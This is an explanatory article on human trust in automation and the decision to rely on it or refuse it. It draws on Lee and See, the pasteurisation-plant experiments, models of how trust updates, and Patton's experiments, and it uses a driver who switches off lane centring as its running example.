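# Trust and the decision to rely on automation, with the case of drivers who switch off self-driving features

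## What trust and reliance mean, and what a driver can switch off

Trust in automation is a topic in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Researchers ask why people hand a task to a machine, why they sometimes take it back, and how well those decisions fit what the machine can do. For example, a driver on a motorway may turn off lane centring, a feature that steers continuously to keep her car in the middle of its lane. She may do this because the feature steers badly, because she wrongly believes it does, or because she prefers to steer even though she knows it works well. Her action looks the same in each case, so researchers have developed terms to distinguish the reasons behind it.

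*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of the field, defines automation as technology that actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. This covers an autopilot, the controller of a paper mill and lane centring. It also covers a collision warning, which does not operate the controls but does select data and decide that something is wrong. The automation's capability is how well it performs a given task in given conditions. The same lane centring can have high capability on a dry motorway with fresh paint and low capability in roadworks, where old and new markings overlap. Reliance, which some studies call dependence, is the behaviour of letting the automation do the task. Lee and See discuss reliance as either on or off, but grant that in practice it comes in degrees. For example, a driver can leave lane centring on and still keep both hands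 firmly on the wheel.

People can rely on automation too much or too little. Lee and See describe the pilots of an Airbus A320 who did not take manual control even as the autopilot crashed the aircraft, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefits the controllers could have brought. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave these errors their usual names, misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on automation when one should not, and it leads to lapses in monitoring and to biased decisions. Disuse is failing to use automation that would have helped. Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which multiply when designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rarely the danger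 occurs. Their third term, abuse, applies to the people who build and install automation. It means automating a job without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator gets whatever tasks are left over. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

Disuse describes a decision, and nobody can identify it by looking at the person alone. The driver who switches off lane centring on the motorway disuses it only if leaving it on would have helped her. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) reported to the US Army, in *A Framework of Automation Use*, that misuse and disuse are both common.

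### Trust as an attitude, reliance as an act

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. This definition fits the driver. She wants to arrive safely and without much effort, she cannot be sure how the feature will handle the next bend, and she could be hurt if it handles the bend badly. Trust is not an issue when a person does not depend on the machine for anything she wants.

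Earlier writers disagreed about what trust is. Some defined it as an expectation, for instance that another person will keep a promise. The organisational researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, which is closer to an intention. Others defined it as the vulnerability that follows once a person has acted. Lee and See resolved this with a framework from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs give rise to attitudes, attitudes incline a person towards an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour as far as circumstances allow. A person's beliefs about a machine come from experience and from other people. An attitude is an evaluation of those beliefs that includes feeling. In this framework, trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour.

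Suppose that on two bends a car using lane centring has run close to a lorry in the next lane. The driver concludes that the feature drifts on bends (a belief). She grows uneasy about leaving the steering to it (her trust falls), decides to take the next bend herself (an intention) and presses the button to switch it off (an act). Other factors can also affect whether a person acts on their trust. Lee and See mention operators who trust a machine and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, and others for whom engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence, a person's belief in their own ability to do the task by hand, also matter. A driver with moderate trust in lane centring and great confidence in her own steering may well switch it off.

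A good deal of research depends on the distinction between trust and reliance. If trust were the act of relying, every driver who switched a feature off would distrust it by definition, and the claim that people reject machines they distrust could never turn out false. Treating the two as separate lets researchers measure each and see how closely they are related, which is often less closely than one would expect.

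A person's trust should also match what the automation can do. Lee and See call this match calibration, and they show it on a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis. On the diagonal, trust matches capability. Above it is overtrust, where trust exceeds capability, which may lead to misuse. Below it is distrust, where trust falls short of capability, which may lead to disuse. This sense of distrust is narrower than the everyday one, because a driver who has little trust in a feature that steers poorly is well calibrated and so does not distrust it. Plotting real data on the graph is difficult because questionnaire scores for trust and rates of steering errors have no common unit.

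A person's trust can also be about right on average and still serve her badly. Lee and See say trust has poor resolution when a large change in the automation's capability changes it only slightly. They also distinguish trust by how specific it is. A driver whose trust has high functional specificity trusts the car's distance-keeping and its steering separately, based on how well each has worked. If her trust has high temporal specificity, it changes with conditions from moment to moment, dropping when heavy rain hides the lane markings and returning when the rain stops. A driver whose trust has neither kind of specificity has one general feeling about the car, and will tend to switch everything off or leave everything on.

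Lee and See argue that a feeling of this sort governs the use of a machine because complexity makes it hard to find out how well the machine works. The driver cannot read the software that finds the lane markings, or test it on every bend and in every light before deciding, and few people could explain the whole system. Trust matters less in stable settings with fixed procedures, because the procedure already specifies what will happen. It matters more as systems become harder to understand and situations harder to foresee. It can then replace supervision when direct observation is impractical, and it is a short cut for choosing under uncertainty.

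### Trusting and merely relying

Many philosophers would object to this way of speaking. In *Trust and Antitrust*, a 1986 essay that still shapes the philosophical debate, Baier asked how trusting people differs from merely relying on them. She answered that trusting someone means depending on their good will towards us, whereas we can rely on a person's habits, fears or greed. After a poisoning scare, she observed, shoppers may have no choice but to keep buying from the local shop: "We can still rely where we no longer trust." When someone fails them, people who trust can find themselves "betrayed, or at least let down", but Kant's neighbours, who used the philosopher's regular habits as a clock, could only have felt disappointed if he had slept in.

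Lane centring looks much more like an alarm clock than like a friend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives the example of an alarm clock whose owner may feel disappointed when it breaks but has not been betrayed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* extends the point to chairs and the weather, which people depend on and are vulnerable to but, according to many philosophers, do not trust.

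Philosophers disagree about what trust adds to reliance. Critics of Baier reply that people trust strangers without presuming any good will, and that a confidence trickster relies on a victim's good will without trusting the victim. Some philosophers hold that seeing little risk in relying on something is enough for trusting it. On that account trust in a machine is unproblematic, though opponents object that the account erases Baier's distinction between trust and reliance.

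Lee and See concede that automation has no intentions, whereas loyalty and benevolence are central to trust between people. They still use the word "trust" for two reasons. First, a machine embodies its designers' intentions through the purpose they gave it. Second, people respond to technology socially, increasingly so as it takes on human traits such as speech, and may attribute motives to it. There is also evidence that trust in machines works partly like trust in people. Lee and See describe an experiment in which Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan had participants run a simulated pasteurisation plant and let them delegate control of a pump. Some knew they were delegating to an automatic controller, while others believed they were delegating to another person, although the same automatic controller actually ran the pump for both groups. In both groups, trust dropped quickly when the pump's control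 got worse. But the decision to delegate was more strongly associated with trust among those who knew they were using a machine. Among those who believed they had a human partner, it also depended on how trustworthy they thought they themselves appeared, which did not affect delegation to the machine. One explanation is that people feel ultimately responsible when they work with a machine but share responsibility when they work with a person.

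So "trust" in this literature means less than it did for Baier, since it involves no good will and nobody who could betray the person trusting. It is still an attitude that researchers can measure and compare with what people do. Baier would probably also have objected to the sequence from belief to behaviour. In *Trust*, a later lecture, she doubted that trust could be classed as only thinking, feeling or willing: "Trust, if it is any of these, is all three." Lee and See allow for feeling, but they have to keep willing separate from trust to ask whether trust leads to use.

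### What a driver can switch off

A driver can switch off several automated features in a modern car, and the consequences depend on the feature. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) provides the standard way to classify these features, with six levels from 0 to 5.

| Feature | What it does | SAE level |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings (lane departure, blind spot, forward collision) | Alert the driver and leave the controls alone | 0 |
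| Automatic emergency braking | Brakes briefly when a collision threatens | 0 |
| Lane correction | Steers briefly when the car drifts towards the edge of its lane | 0 |
| Adaptive cruise control | Continuously controls speed and the gap to the car ahead | 1 |
| Lane centring | Continuously steers | 1 |
| Supervised self-driving | Continuously steers and controls speed together | 2 |

At Level 0 the driver does all the driving, with at most a warning or a momentary intervention from the car. At Level 1 the car continuously handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both. The driver must watch the road at all three levels, each of which is labeled "You drive, you monitor" in the chart *Levels of Automation* from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. At Level 3 the system does all the driving in limited conditions, and the person doesn't have to supervise but must take over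 when the system requests it. At Level 4 the system also handles its own failures, within a limited area or set of conditions, so nobody in the vehicle has to watch. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) gives Waymo's cars as the current example. Level 5 would cover any road and weather that a typically skilled human driver could manage.

The technical terms do not always match ordinary usage. SAE International does not count warnings, emergency braking or lane correction as driving automation, because they do not take over part of the driving for a sustained period, though all of them are automation on Lee and See's definition. SAE International calls Level 1 "driver assistance", but acknowledges that people commonly use the phrase for features that only warn or intervene briefly, which is the more useful sense here. Partial automation is Level 2, where the car steers and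 controls speed while the driver supervises. Driverless operation begins at Level 4, where nobody in the vehicle has to supervise or stand ready to take over. NHTSA avoids the term "self-driving" for the higher levels, partly because people often wrongly connect it with what drivers must do in today's cars.

A level of automation describes the features in use at a given moment, not the car. If the driver on the motorway was using adaptive cruise control with lane centring, she was at Level 2, and she dropped to Level 1 when she switched off lane centring. She had to watch the road at both levels. According to SAE International, a driver who stops watching while adaptive cruise control is on is still the driver and is neglecting that role. Relying on partial automation is therefore awkward, because trust ordinarily lets people stop checking, but at Level 2 the driver has to keep checking while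 the car steers. She misuses the automation if she trusts it enough to look away. If she finds that supervising the steering is as much work as steering, she has a reason to switch it off that has little to do with how well it steers.

Switching off a warning or emergency braking is different from switching off lane centring, a change the driver feels in her hands at once. With emergency braking off, the car drives as it did before, perhaps for years, until the one occasion when the brakes would have come on. The driver gives up protection against a rare event and gets almost no everyday evidence of what it was worth, whereas she notices needless warnings on every trip.

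The driver also has less power to refuse automation as the levels rise. At Levels 1 and 2, she decides when to engage and disengage the system. At Levels 1 to 3, the system must disengage immediately when she asks. At Levels 4 and 5, it may delay disengaging until it has brought the car to a safe stop or a person has taken over the driving, so a passenger who has lost trust in it may have to keep riding for a while.

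## How trust in a machine is gained, lost and kept low

A driver usually has some opinion of lane centring before she first turns it on. She may have read the manual, heard a colleague complain about the feature, or owned an earlier car that steered badly. Her opinion then changes with what happens on the road, but only while she keeps using the feature. If she stops using it because of a fault, her low opinion can remain after the fault is fixed.

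### What people judge and how they judge it

Lee and See sort the information behind trust into three kinds, which Lee and Moray had distinguished in a 1992 experiment. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliable and predictable it has been. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether someone is using it as they intended. The driver judges performance when she notices how well the car has kept its lane. She judges process when she learns that a camera finds the painted lines, and purpose when she reads that the manufacturer meant the feature for motorways.

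People also reason from one kind of information to another. A driver who knows about the camera can expect trouble in roadworks she has never driven through. If the car instead wanders on a freshly painted motorway, what she sees contradicts what she inferred, and Lee and See expect such mismatches to damage trust. They also expect trust based on several kinds of information to be steadier than trust based on one. This may be why trust in automation looks robust in some studies and fragile in others.

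A person can take in this information by analysis, by analogy or by feeling. Someone using analysis estimates how likely the machine is to fail and how much harm a failure would do. Lee and See doubt that people do this often, since even expert decision makers seldom compare their options exhaustively. Someone using analogy puts the machine in a category and trusts it as they trust the rest of that category, much as people trust an engineer they have never met because engineers are trained and regulated. Reputation and gossip also work this way. People tend to respond more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but in an experiment by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller, cited by Lee and See, gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted this effect.

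Lee and See give feeling the largest role in trust. Their main evidence is a gambling game that Bechara, Damasio and colleagues used with healthy people and with patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex. The healthy players' skin conductance, a sign of emotional arousal, began to rise before risky choices, and they started to avoid those choices before they could explain the risk. The patients could still reason well but played much worse. The game involved no automation, so it supports the claim about machines only indirectly. A plant operator whom the sociologist Shoshana Zuboff interviewed is a closer example. He had run a boiler by its sounds and the colour of the fire until the company computerised the controls. He told her, "I feel uncomfortable being away from these sights and smells."

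### Trust before and during use

Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed studies of trust in automation published between 2002 and 2013 and divided trust by its source into three layers, which Jieun Lee (2020) describes in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, which varies with age, gender, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on circumstances, including workload, risk, mood and self-confidence. Learned trust concerns the particular system. Part of it forms before the first use, from the system's reputation or experience with similar machines, and the rest changes as the person watches the system perform.

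The layers can conflict. A driver who is wary of machines in general may still trust one car's lane centring because it has worked well for her for a year, and may trust it less on a rainy night. Lee and See note that in relationships between people, disposition matters most at the start, when the situation is ambiguous, and less as experience builds up.

A trusting disposition is also different from gullibility. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman gave people a questionnaire on their tendency to be complacent about automation, then had them monitor an automated system whose reliability stayed constant. High scorers detected 53.4% of its failures and low scorers 18.7%, the opposite of what one would expect. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine they are using, but leave this for others to investigate.

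### The pasteurisation experiments

Much of the early evidence on how trust changes comes from simulated pasteurisation plants like the one Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan used. A pump sends raw milk from a vat to a heater, and the operator tries to pasteurise as much of it as possible. In the version that Jieun Lee programmed, milk hotter than 85 °C burns and goes to waste, while milk cooler than 70 °C returns to the vat. The operator can type in the pump's rate or leave it to an automatic controller. Researchers can introduce a fault and ask operators how much they trust the pump.

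Lee and Moray used the plant in 1992 to follow trust over time. Trust fell most right after a fault, but the fault continued to depress it for a while. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a thesis on experiments with the plant, reports that the effects of temporary and continuing faults were spread over several trials. According to Lee and See, trust declined and then recovered when the fault was brief. When the fault was permanent, trust declined until operators understood it and learned to work around it. Trust did not return fully to its earlier level, even when the controller became reliable again.

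Lee and See describe this pattern with a first-order differential equation, which in its simplest form is

dT/dt = (T* − T) / τ

Here T is a person's trust, T* is the level that the machine's present behaviour would eventually produce, and τ is the time constant, which measures how slowly the person adjusts. After a time τ, about 37% of the gap between T and T* remains. A person with a long time constant is slow to lose trust in a machine that has gone wrong, and slow to regain it after a repair. A weakness of the equation is that, on its own, it implies trust would eventually recover fully.

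Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, used the same kind of plant to study which faults affect trust. According to Jieun Lee, their operators were six male engineering students. Muir and Moray varied how accurately the pump delivered the requested flow and how accurately its display reported that flow. Operators based their trust mainly on how competent the pump seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust significantly, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function of an automatic component spread to another function of the same component, but not to independent components in the plant.

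A fault's predictability affected trust as much as its size did. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large but constant error. An operator can correct for a pump that always delivers 10% too much by asking for less, but she can't correct for one that sometimes delivers a little too much and sometimes a little too little.

These results come from very few people, and attempts to repeat them have had mixed success. Jieun Lee ran the experiment with twelve male students at the University of Tsukuba and left out three whose simulated plants crashed. An unpredictable display lowered average trust from 83 to 75 on a scale of 100, but errors in the pump's control had no significant overall effect. In a later experiment with twelve engineering students, six women and six men, an unpredictable display lowered trust in the pump's control from about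 81 to 69, even though the display does not affect the control. This fits Muir and Moray's finding that distrust spreads within a component.

The replications disagreed with the original more clearly about the order in which trust develops. Muir had expected trust in machines to grow as it does between romantic partners, from predictable behaviour to a belief that the partner is dependable, and then to faith. The original experiment found the reverse order, with faith the best predictor of operators' trust at first and predictability the best at the end. In Jieun Lee's first replication, dependability was the best predictor throughout. FORRT, which catalogues attempts to repeat published research, lists the 2021 replication as failed in its entry on *Trust in automation. Part II*.

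Lee and See had already offered a possible explanation for the reversed order. People often have a written description of a new machine's purpose but no record of its performance, so at first their trust rests mostly on faith in the design. On this view, trust has no fixed stages and depends on the information available. Familiarity with automation may matter too. Jieun Lee's first group left the pump on automatic for about 64% of the time, compared with under 12% in the 1996 experiment.

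### A rule for updating trust

In more recent experiments, people rate their trust after every use, which shows how much a single success or failure changes it. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) had 75 participants complete 40 trials of a memory test with an automated aid. Failures changed trust more than successes did. The changes also showed outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, and a contrast effect, in which people judge an experience against others they have had.

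Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, built a rule to match three findings of this kind. Present trust depends on trust a moment ago, failures usually count for more than successes, and trust settles down with repeated use. The rule has two running totals, a for good experience and b for bad, and

trust = a / (a + b)

Each success adds a fixed amount to a, and each failure adds a fixed amount to b. The two totals define a beta distribution, a curve showing how likely each level of trust between 0 and 1 is. The mean of this distribution is the fraction a/(a + b). The starting values of a and b represent what the person believed before the first use, so they would reflect dispositional trust and reputation.

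Suppose a driver starts with a = 9 and b = 1, each success adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 10 to b. These numbers are hypothetical.

| What has happened | a | b | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | 9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| One failure | 9 | 11 | 0.45 |
| Then 3 faultless uses | 12 | 11 | 0.52 |
| 35 faultless uses in all | 44 | 11 | 0.80 |
| 90 faultless uses in all | 99 | 11 | 0.90 |

One failure halves her trust, and she needs 35 faultless uses to bring it back to 0.80. With longer experience, she would have lost less trust. If she had started with a = 90 and b = 10, her trust would also have been 0.90, but the same failure would have reduced it only to 0.82.

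If the machine works with a constant probability r, and she keeps using it, her trust approaches

r·s / (r·s + (1 − r)·f)

where s is the weight of a success and f the weight of a failure. With the weights above, trust approaches 0.91 for a machine that works 99% of the time, 0.66 at 95% and 0.47 at 90%. Trust thus settles below the machine's success rate even after unlimited experience. This need not be irrational. If a failure really costs the driver ten times what a success gains her, long-run trust is above 0.5 exactly when using the machine pays off on average.

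Guo and Yang tested the rule on 39 people who had worked with four simulated surveillance drones. The drones detected threats with 70%, 80% or 90% reliability, and each person rated their trust after each of 100 trials. Guo and Yang fitted the rule to each person's first ten ratings, then updated it with a new rating every ten trials. Its predictions had a typical error of 0.072 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models. With updates only every 25 trials, the error rose to 0.085. For most people, failures did weigh more than successes.

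The rule did not fit everyone. Guo and Yang called the people whose trust followed it Bayesian decision makers. They called the others "oscillators", whose trust swung widely, or "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low throughout. Four of the 39 people almost always reported very low trust.

### When the machine gets better or worse

Guo and Yang assume that the machine's reliability stays the same and that the person learns at once whether it succeeded. Neither assumption held in an online experiment with 98 people. Participants saw an image of blue and orange squares, split 51 to 49, for 1.2 seconds and had to say which colour was more common. An automated aid gave its recommendation first. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for some participants and fell from 100% to 50% for others. Participants knew that the aid's accuracy might vary, but received no feedback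 on whether they or the aid had been right.

Trust declined after a delay when the aid got worse, but it also declined when the aid got better. In the group whose aid had started at 50% reliability, trust did not rise even during the last 50 trials, when every recommendation was correct. In a second experiment, another 49 people used an aid whose reliability increased from 70% to 100%. Their trust rose as the aid improved and then levelled off.

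Under the beta rule, 50 successes in a row would have raised trust at least a little. People who began with an aid no better than chance may have stopped paying attention to it, or they may have missed the improvement because the images were so hard to judge and they received no feedback. Participants in the first experiment seem to have followed the aid at least some of the time, since their accuracy rose and fell with its reliability. As the aid improved, their performance rose but their stated trust fell.

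Earlier research reviewed by Lee and See found a similar effect. When automation was unreliable at first, trust and reliance stayed lower even after it improved. Trust held up better when reliability started high and then fell. Some studies also found a level of reliability below which trust drops steeply, but estimates range from 60% to 90% and depend on the system, so 70% is not a general standard for when automation becomes trustworthy. A colour aid that is wrong 30% of the time may still be useful, but few people would want a car that failed to keep its lane that often.

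### How distrust sustains itself

In these experiments, people kept seeing what the automation did whether they trusted it or not, but a driver who switches it off no longer sees how it performs. Suppose the driver in the worked example uses lane centring only when her trust is above 0.5. After the one failure her trust is 0.45, so she stops using it. Three faultless uses would bring her trust back above 0.5, but without them her totals stay at a = 9 and b = 11, and her trust stays at 0.45 however well the feature works. If it works 99% of the time, continued use would eventually have brought her trust to about 0.91.

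Lee and See describe the same loop without quantifying it. People are unlikely to use a system they don't trust, and if they don't use it, they learn little about what it can do, so their trust is unlikely to grow. Muir and Moray found the first step of this loop in their simulated plant, where operators used the automation when they trusted it and controlled the pump by hand when they didn't.

Denrell and March (2001) called the general pattern the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, not even a cold one. They studied how people and organisations learn when past experience also determines what they try next. Someone who overrates an option keeps choosing it and can discover the mistake, but someone who underrates it stops choosing it and so learns nothing more about it. Underestimates therefore last longer than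 overestimates, even among people who weigh success and failure equally, because anyone's first few tries can go badly by chance.

The loop can also magnify small differences between people. A second driver who starts with a = 12 and b = 1 has an initial trust of 0.92 instead of 0.90. The same failure lowers it to 0.52, so she keeps using the system. After 35 faultless uses her trust is 0.81, while the first driver's is still 0.45. A researcher who measured their trust at that point might well attribute the difference to personality. Lee and See suggest that such divergence may explain part of the large variation between individuals in studies of trust.

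When an operator distrusts automation and stops relying on it, how much she can still learn about it depends on the kind of automation. She can ignore a display that highlights possible targets and still notice whether it highlights the right ones, but she cannot see how well an automatic controller would run a pump while she is running it herself. Lee and See think this may be one reason trust did not fully recover in Lee and Moray's experiment. Lane centring is like the pump controller, because a driver who is steering cannot see how the car would have steered. A blind-spot warning is more like the display, because she can disregard it and still notice whether it is right, but only if she leaves it on.

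People watch a machine less closely when they trust it, so they may miss its occasional faults, and trust that is already too high can keep growing. Distrust can also persist in people who have plenty of evidence to learn from. The four people in Guo and Yang's data who reported very low trust received the drones' alerts through all 100 trials. The loop makes trust even harder to regain for people who see less evidence. Kraus and colleagues (2019), in *The more you know*, point out that distrustful drivers would keep control even where the automation could drive more safely and efficiently overall.

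### Repairing trust

New evidence can break the loop if the person can get it without first trusting the machine. The simplest example is a report from someone else. Suppose the first driver has a colleague who uses the same lane centring every day, and she counts each faultless trip he reports as half of one of her own. Five such trips would bring her trust to 0.51, enough for her to try the feature again. *TIP* (2023), a later model of trust in teams with several people and several robots, includes how trust spreads through the team.

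Reports from other people are useful only if they are accurate. In Bliss, Dunn and Fuller's experiment, people responded faster to warnings because gossip had misinformed them about the false alarms. A colleague with a newer car might persuade the driver to trust a feature that works less well in the driver's older car, and complaints can spread as easily as praise.

She could also experiment. Lee and See describe operators who knowingly accept worse performance for a while to learn how the automation behaves. The driver might turn on lane centring for a few minutes on an empty, straight road with her hands on the wheel, where a failure would do little harm. By the rule above, three faultless trials would take her back over 0.5, but success on an empty road gives her little reason to trust the car on a bend beside a lorry.

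Trust in a machine can recover quite well if people keep using it. Jieun Lee describes a driving study by Kraus and colleagues of a car that drives itself but sometimes asks the driver to take over. Trust grew during faultless driving, and a request caused by a system failure lowered it only briefly. In her own experiments, trust also recovered after a fault once the machine had worked without error for a while. These results look more hopeful than Lee and Moray's, in which trust never quite returned to its earlier level. But trust recovered through further experience with the machine, and a driver who switches the feature off after the first failure will not get that experience.

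Trust can sometimes recover even if the fault remains. In the pasteurisation plant, operators could develop trust despite a systematic fault when they found a way to control for it. Lee and See report that people rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. A driver who learns that her car drifts only on tight bends can take those bends herself and leave lane centring on for the rest of the motorway. Explaining why a machine fails can also help, though it can raise trust more than the machine's performance justifies.

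## How trust becomes a decision to use or refuse automation

A driver who trusts lane centring may still choose to steer herself. In 1994 Lee and Moray proposed that people weigh their trust in a machine against their confidence in doing the task themselves. In their simulated pasteurisation plant, operators tended to choose automatic control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control when it was lower.

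### Trust minus self-confidence

Lee first reported these experiments in his thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*. Operators could leave each of three controllers on automatic or take over by hand, and they rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. Lee fitted a time-series model, which predicts behaviour on one trial partly from earlier trials. With trust, self-confidence and a fixed bias for each operator, the model explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of automatic control, depending on the controller. A further experiment with different faults gave the same result. The biases matched the operators' general attitudes towards automation, so two operators with identical ratings could still choose differently.

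These percentages overstate how much trust and self-confidence explain by themselves. According to Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, use also depended on the operator's previous use of automatic control. A model that includes previous use can fit well even if the operator's current trust and self-confidence have only a modest effect.

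Use did not rise in a straight line with the difference between trust and self-confidence. Operators seldom ran a controller automatically for only part of a trial, so an S-shaped curve, the logit function, described their behaviour better:

use = 100 / (1 + e^(−k(x − b)))

Here x is trust minus self-confidence, and use is the percentage chance of choosing automatic control. The number k sets how steep the curve is, and b sets where it crosses 50%. The curve that fitted Gao and Lee's computer-simulated operators had k = 5.13 and b = −0.09. On that curve, a person whose trust equals her self-confidence chooses automatic control 61% of the time. If her trust is 0.3 higher, she chooses it 88% of the time, and if it is 0.3 lower, 25%. Small changes in trust or self-confidence therefore affect her choice most when the two are nearly equal.

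Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, report that before severe accidents in the simulated plant, operators switched to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible. But when disturbances impaired manual control, very few switched to automatic, even when staying in manual led to a catastrophic failure. A general preference for manual control probably doesn't explain this, since Gao and Lee report that operators in similar experiments leaned towards automatic control. Perhaps the operators stayed confident in themselves despite their failures, or blamed the plant for them.

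### The choice as a comparison of costs

Another way to model the driver's choice is to compare the loss she expects from each option. As an illustration, suppose lane centring makes an error on 1 trip in 1,000 and the driver makes one on 2. An error counts as a loss of 100 units, and the effort of steering by hand counts as 0.1 units per trip. The expected loss per trip is then 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 with the feature and 0.002 × 100 + 0.1 = 0.3 by hand, so she would do better to use the feature.

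But she has to decide based on what she believes. She thinks the feature errs on 4 trips in 1,000 and that she errs on 1. She compares 0.4 for the feature with 0.2 for steering by hand and switches the feature off. If a long, tiring trip raises the effort of steering to 0.4, the total for steering by hand rises to 0.5 by her estimate, so she turns the feature on, although she distrusts it as much as before.

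| Case | Cost with the feature | Cost by hand | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| True error rates | 0.10 | 0.30 | Use |
| Her beliefs | 0.40 | 0.20 | Refuse |
| Her beliefs, effort of 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Use |
| Her beliefs, an error costs only 20 | 0.08 | 0.12 | Use |
| She corrects only her belief about herself | 0.40 | 0.30 | Refuse |
| She corrects only her belief about the feature | 0.10 | 0.20 | Use |

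In general, she uses the feature when

(feature's believed error rate − her own believed error rate) × cost of an error < effort saved

A driver's trust affects the error rate she expects from the feature, and her self-confidence affects the error rate she expects from herself. Her decision can change while both stay the same, because it also depends on how much damage an error would do and how much effort the feature saves. She might use the feature in slow traffic, where an error would do little damage, and refuse it at motorway speed. If she has to supervise the feature, it saves her less than the full effort of steering, and it may even add effort if supervising is harder work than steering.

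The last two rows show that learning the feature's true error rate changes her decision, but learning that she errs twice as often as she thought does not, because she still believes the feature is much worse. If her beliefs about the feature had been less extreme, correcting her opinion of herself could have been enough.

Few drivers make such calculations. Gao and Lee discuss a similar expected-value analysis by Sheridan and Parasuraman, and point out that it identifies the best choice but does not describe how people choose. To make the calculation, people would also have to know roughly how much the automation helps them, and experiments suggest they often don't.

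### Patton's experiments on self-confidence and workload

In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) ran three experiments in which people tried a task with and without an automated aid, then chose whether to have it on. The aid only gave advice, so the person always carried out the action.

In the first experiment, 155 students ran a simulated warehouse. Each truck took 19 to 29 seconds to fill, and the students then had three seconds to dispatch it. Meanwhile, they had to match four-letter package codes on the other half of the screen. An aid displayed the word "DISPATCH" when a truck was supposedly full, and was 86% reliable. Patton made the matching harder by using letters that look alike. Accuracy fell from 93% to 81% in matching and from 63% to 57% in dispatching, but the students' self-confidence hardly changed. Their use of the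 aid was also similar, at 60% at one level of difficulty and 55% at the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Students who never turned on the aid trusted it less than the others, but those who used it on one of two occasions trusted it about as much as those who used it on both. Self-confidence differed among all three groups and was lowest among students who used the aid both times. The students gave these ratings after choosing whether to use the aid, so some may have adjusted their opinions to fit their choices.

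Students who started the task by hand were more likely to use the aid later than students who started with it, which Patton did not expect. Trust minus self-confidence was about the same in both groups, so it cannot explain the difference. Patton suggests that the students who had first struggled alone noticed the aid's benefit more.

In the second experiment, 51 people recruited online steered a ship around a screen and tried to work out which of 5, 10, 15 or 20 other ships was following it. The aid highlighted suspects in yellow or red. It raised accuracy from 26% to 43%, but people who did badly without it were no more likely to use it than people who did well. The correlation between unaided accuracy and use was 0.007, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. People used the aid on 52% of trials with 5 ships and 63% with 20, but the differences across the four numbers of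 ships were not statistically significant overall. Trust minus self-confidence correlated with use at 0.27, just short of significance.

Patton widened the range of difficulty in the third experiment, with 90 people and 2, 15 or 28 ships. Use of the aid rose from 45% to 78% and then 83%. Trust minus self-confidence also rose, from −0.11 to 0.97 and 1.18, mainly because people became less confident in themselves. This difference correlated with use at 0.32 across people and conditions, compared with −0.28 for self-confidence alone and 0.12 for trust alone. A correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about 10% of the variance in use. In a regression, the number of ships and self-confidence predicted use, but trust and perceived workload did not.

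The 10% is not directly comparable with Lee's 60.9% to 86.5%. Lee followed the same operators from trial to trial and used a model that accounted for each operator's bias and earlier choices, whereas Patton's correlations mostly compare different people. A driver may respond strongly to changes in her own trust even if her questionnaire rating is a poor guide to whether she uses lane centring more than other drivers do.

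Patton's results therefore support the direction of Lee and Moray's finding. But the difference between trust and self-confidence predicted use only slightly better than self-confidence did, so there is less reason to single out that difference. Patton also cites an experiment by Wiczorek and Meyer in which people whose trust in the automation was lower than their self-confidence still did not always work by hand.

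Workload probably matters more in a car than in these experiments, where people looking for a hostile ship had nothing else to do. Patton observes that a driver may turn on automation so she can eat breakfast on the way to work, even if she thinks she drives well. At Level 2, that would be misuse if eating kept her from watching the road.

### Drivers' self-confidence and the safety they demand

Self-confidence may not match ability. In Patton's third experiment, people's self-confidence had a correlation of only 0.34 with their unaided accuracy. Drivers tend to overrate their own ability. Most people tend to rate themselves above average, which psychologists call the better-than-average effect, or illusory superiority.

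Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, measured this effect in two national surveys of Americans. In the first, they analyzed answers from 1,745 people about what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like them. The median answer was 66%. Respondents had no way to say they were worse than average, and many could have been right, since a few very bad drivers could cause enough accidents to make most people safer than the mean. The second survey avoided both problems by asking 896 people what percentage of drivers they were safer than. The median answer was 76%, although only half of all drivers can be safer than the median driver.

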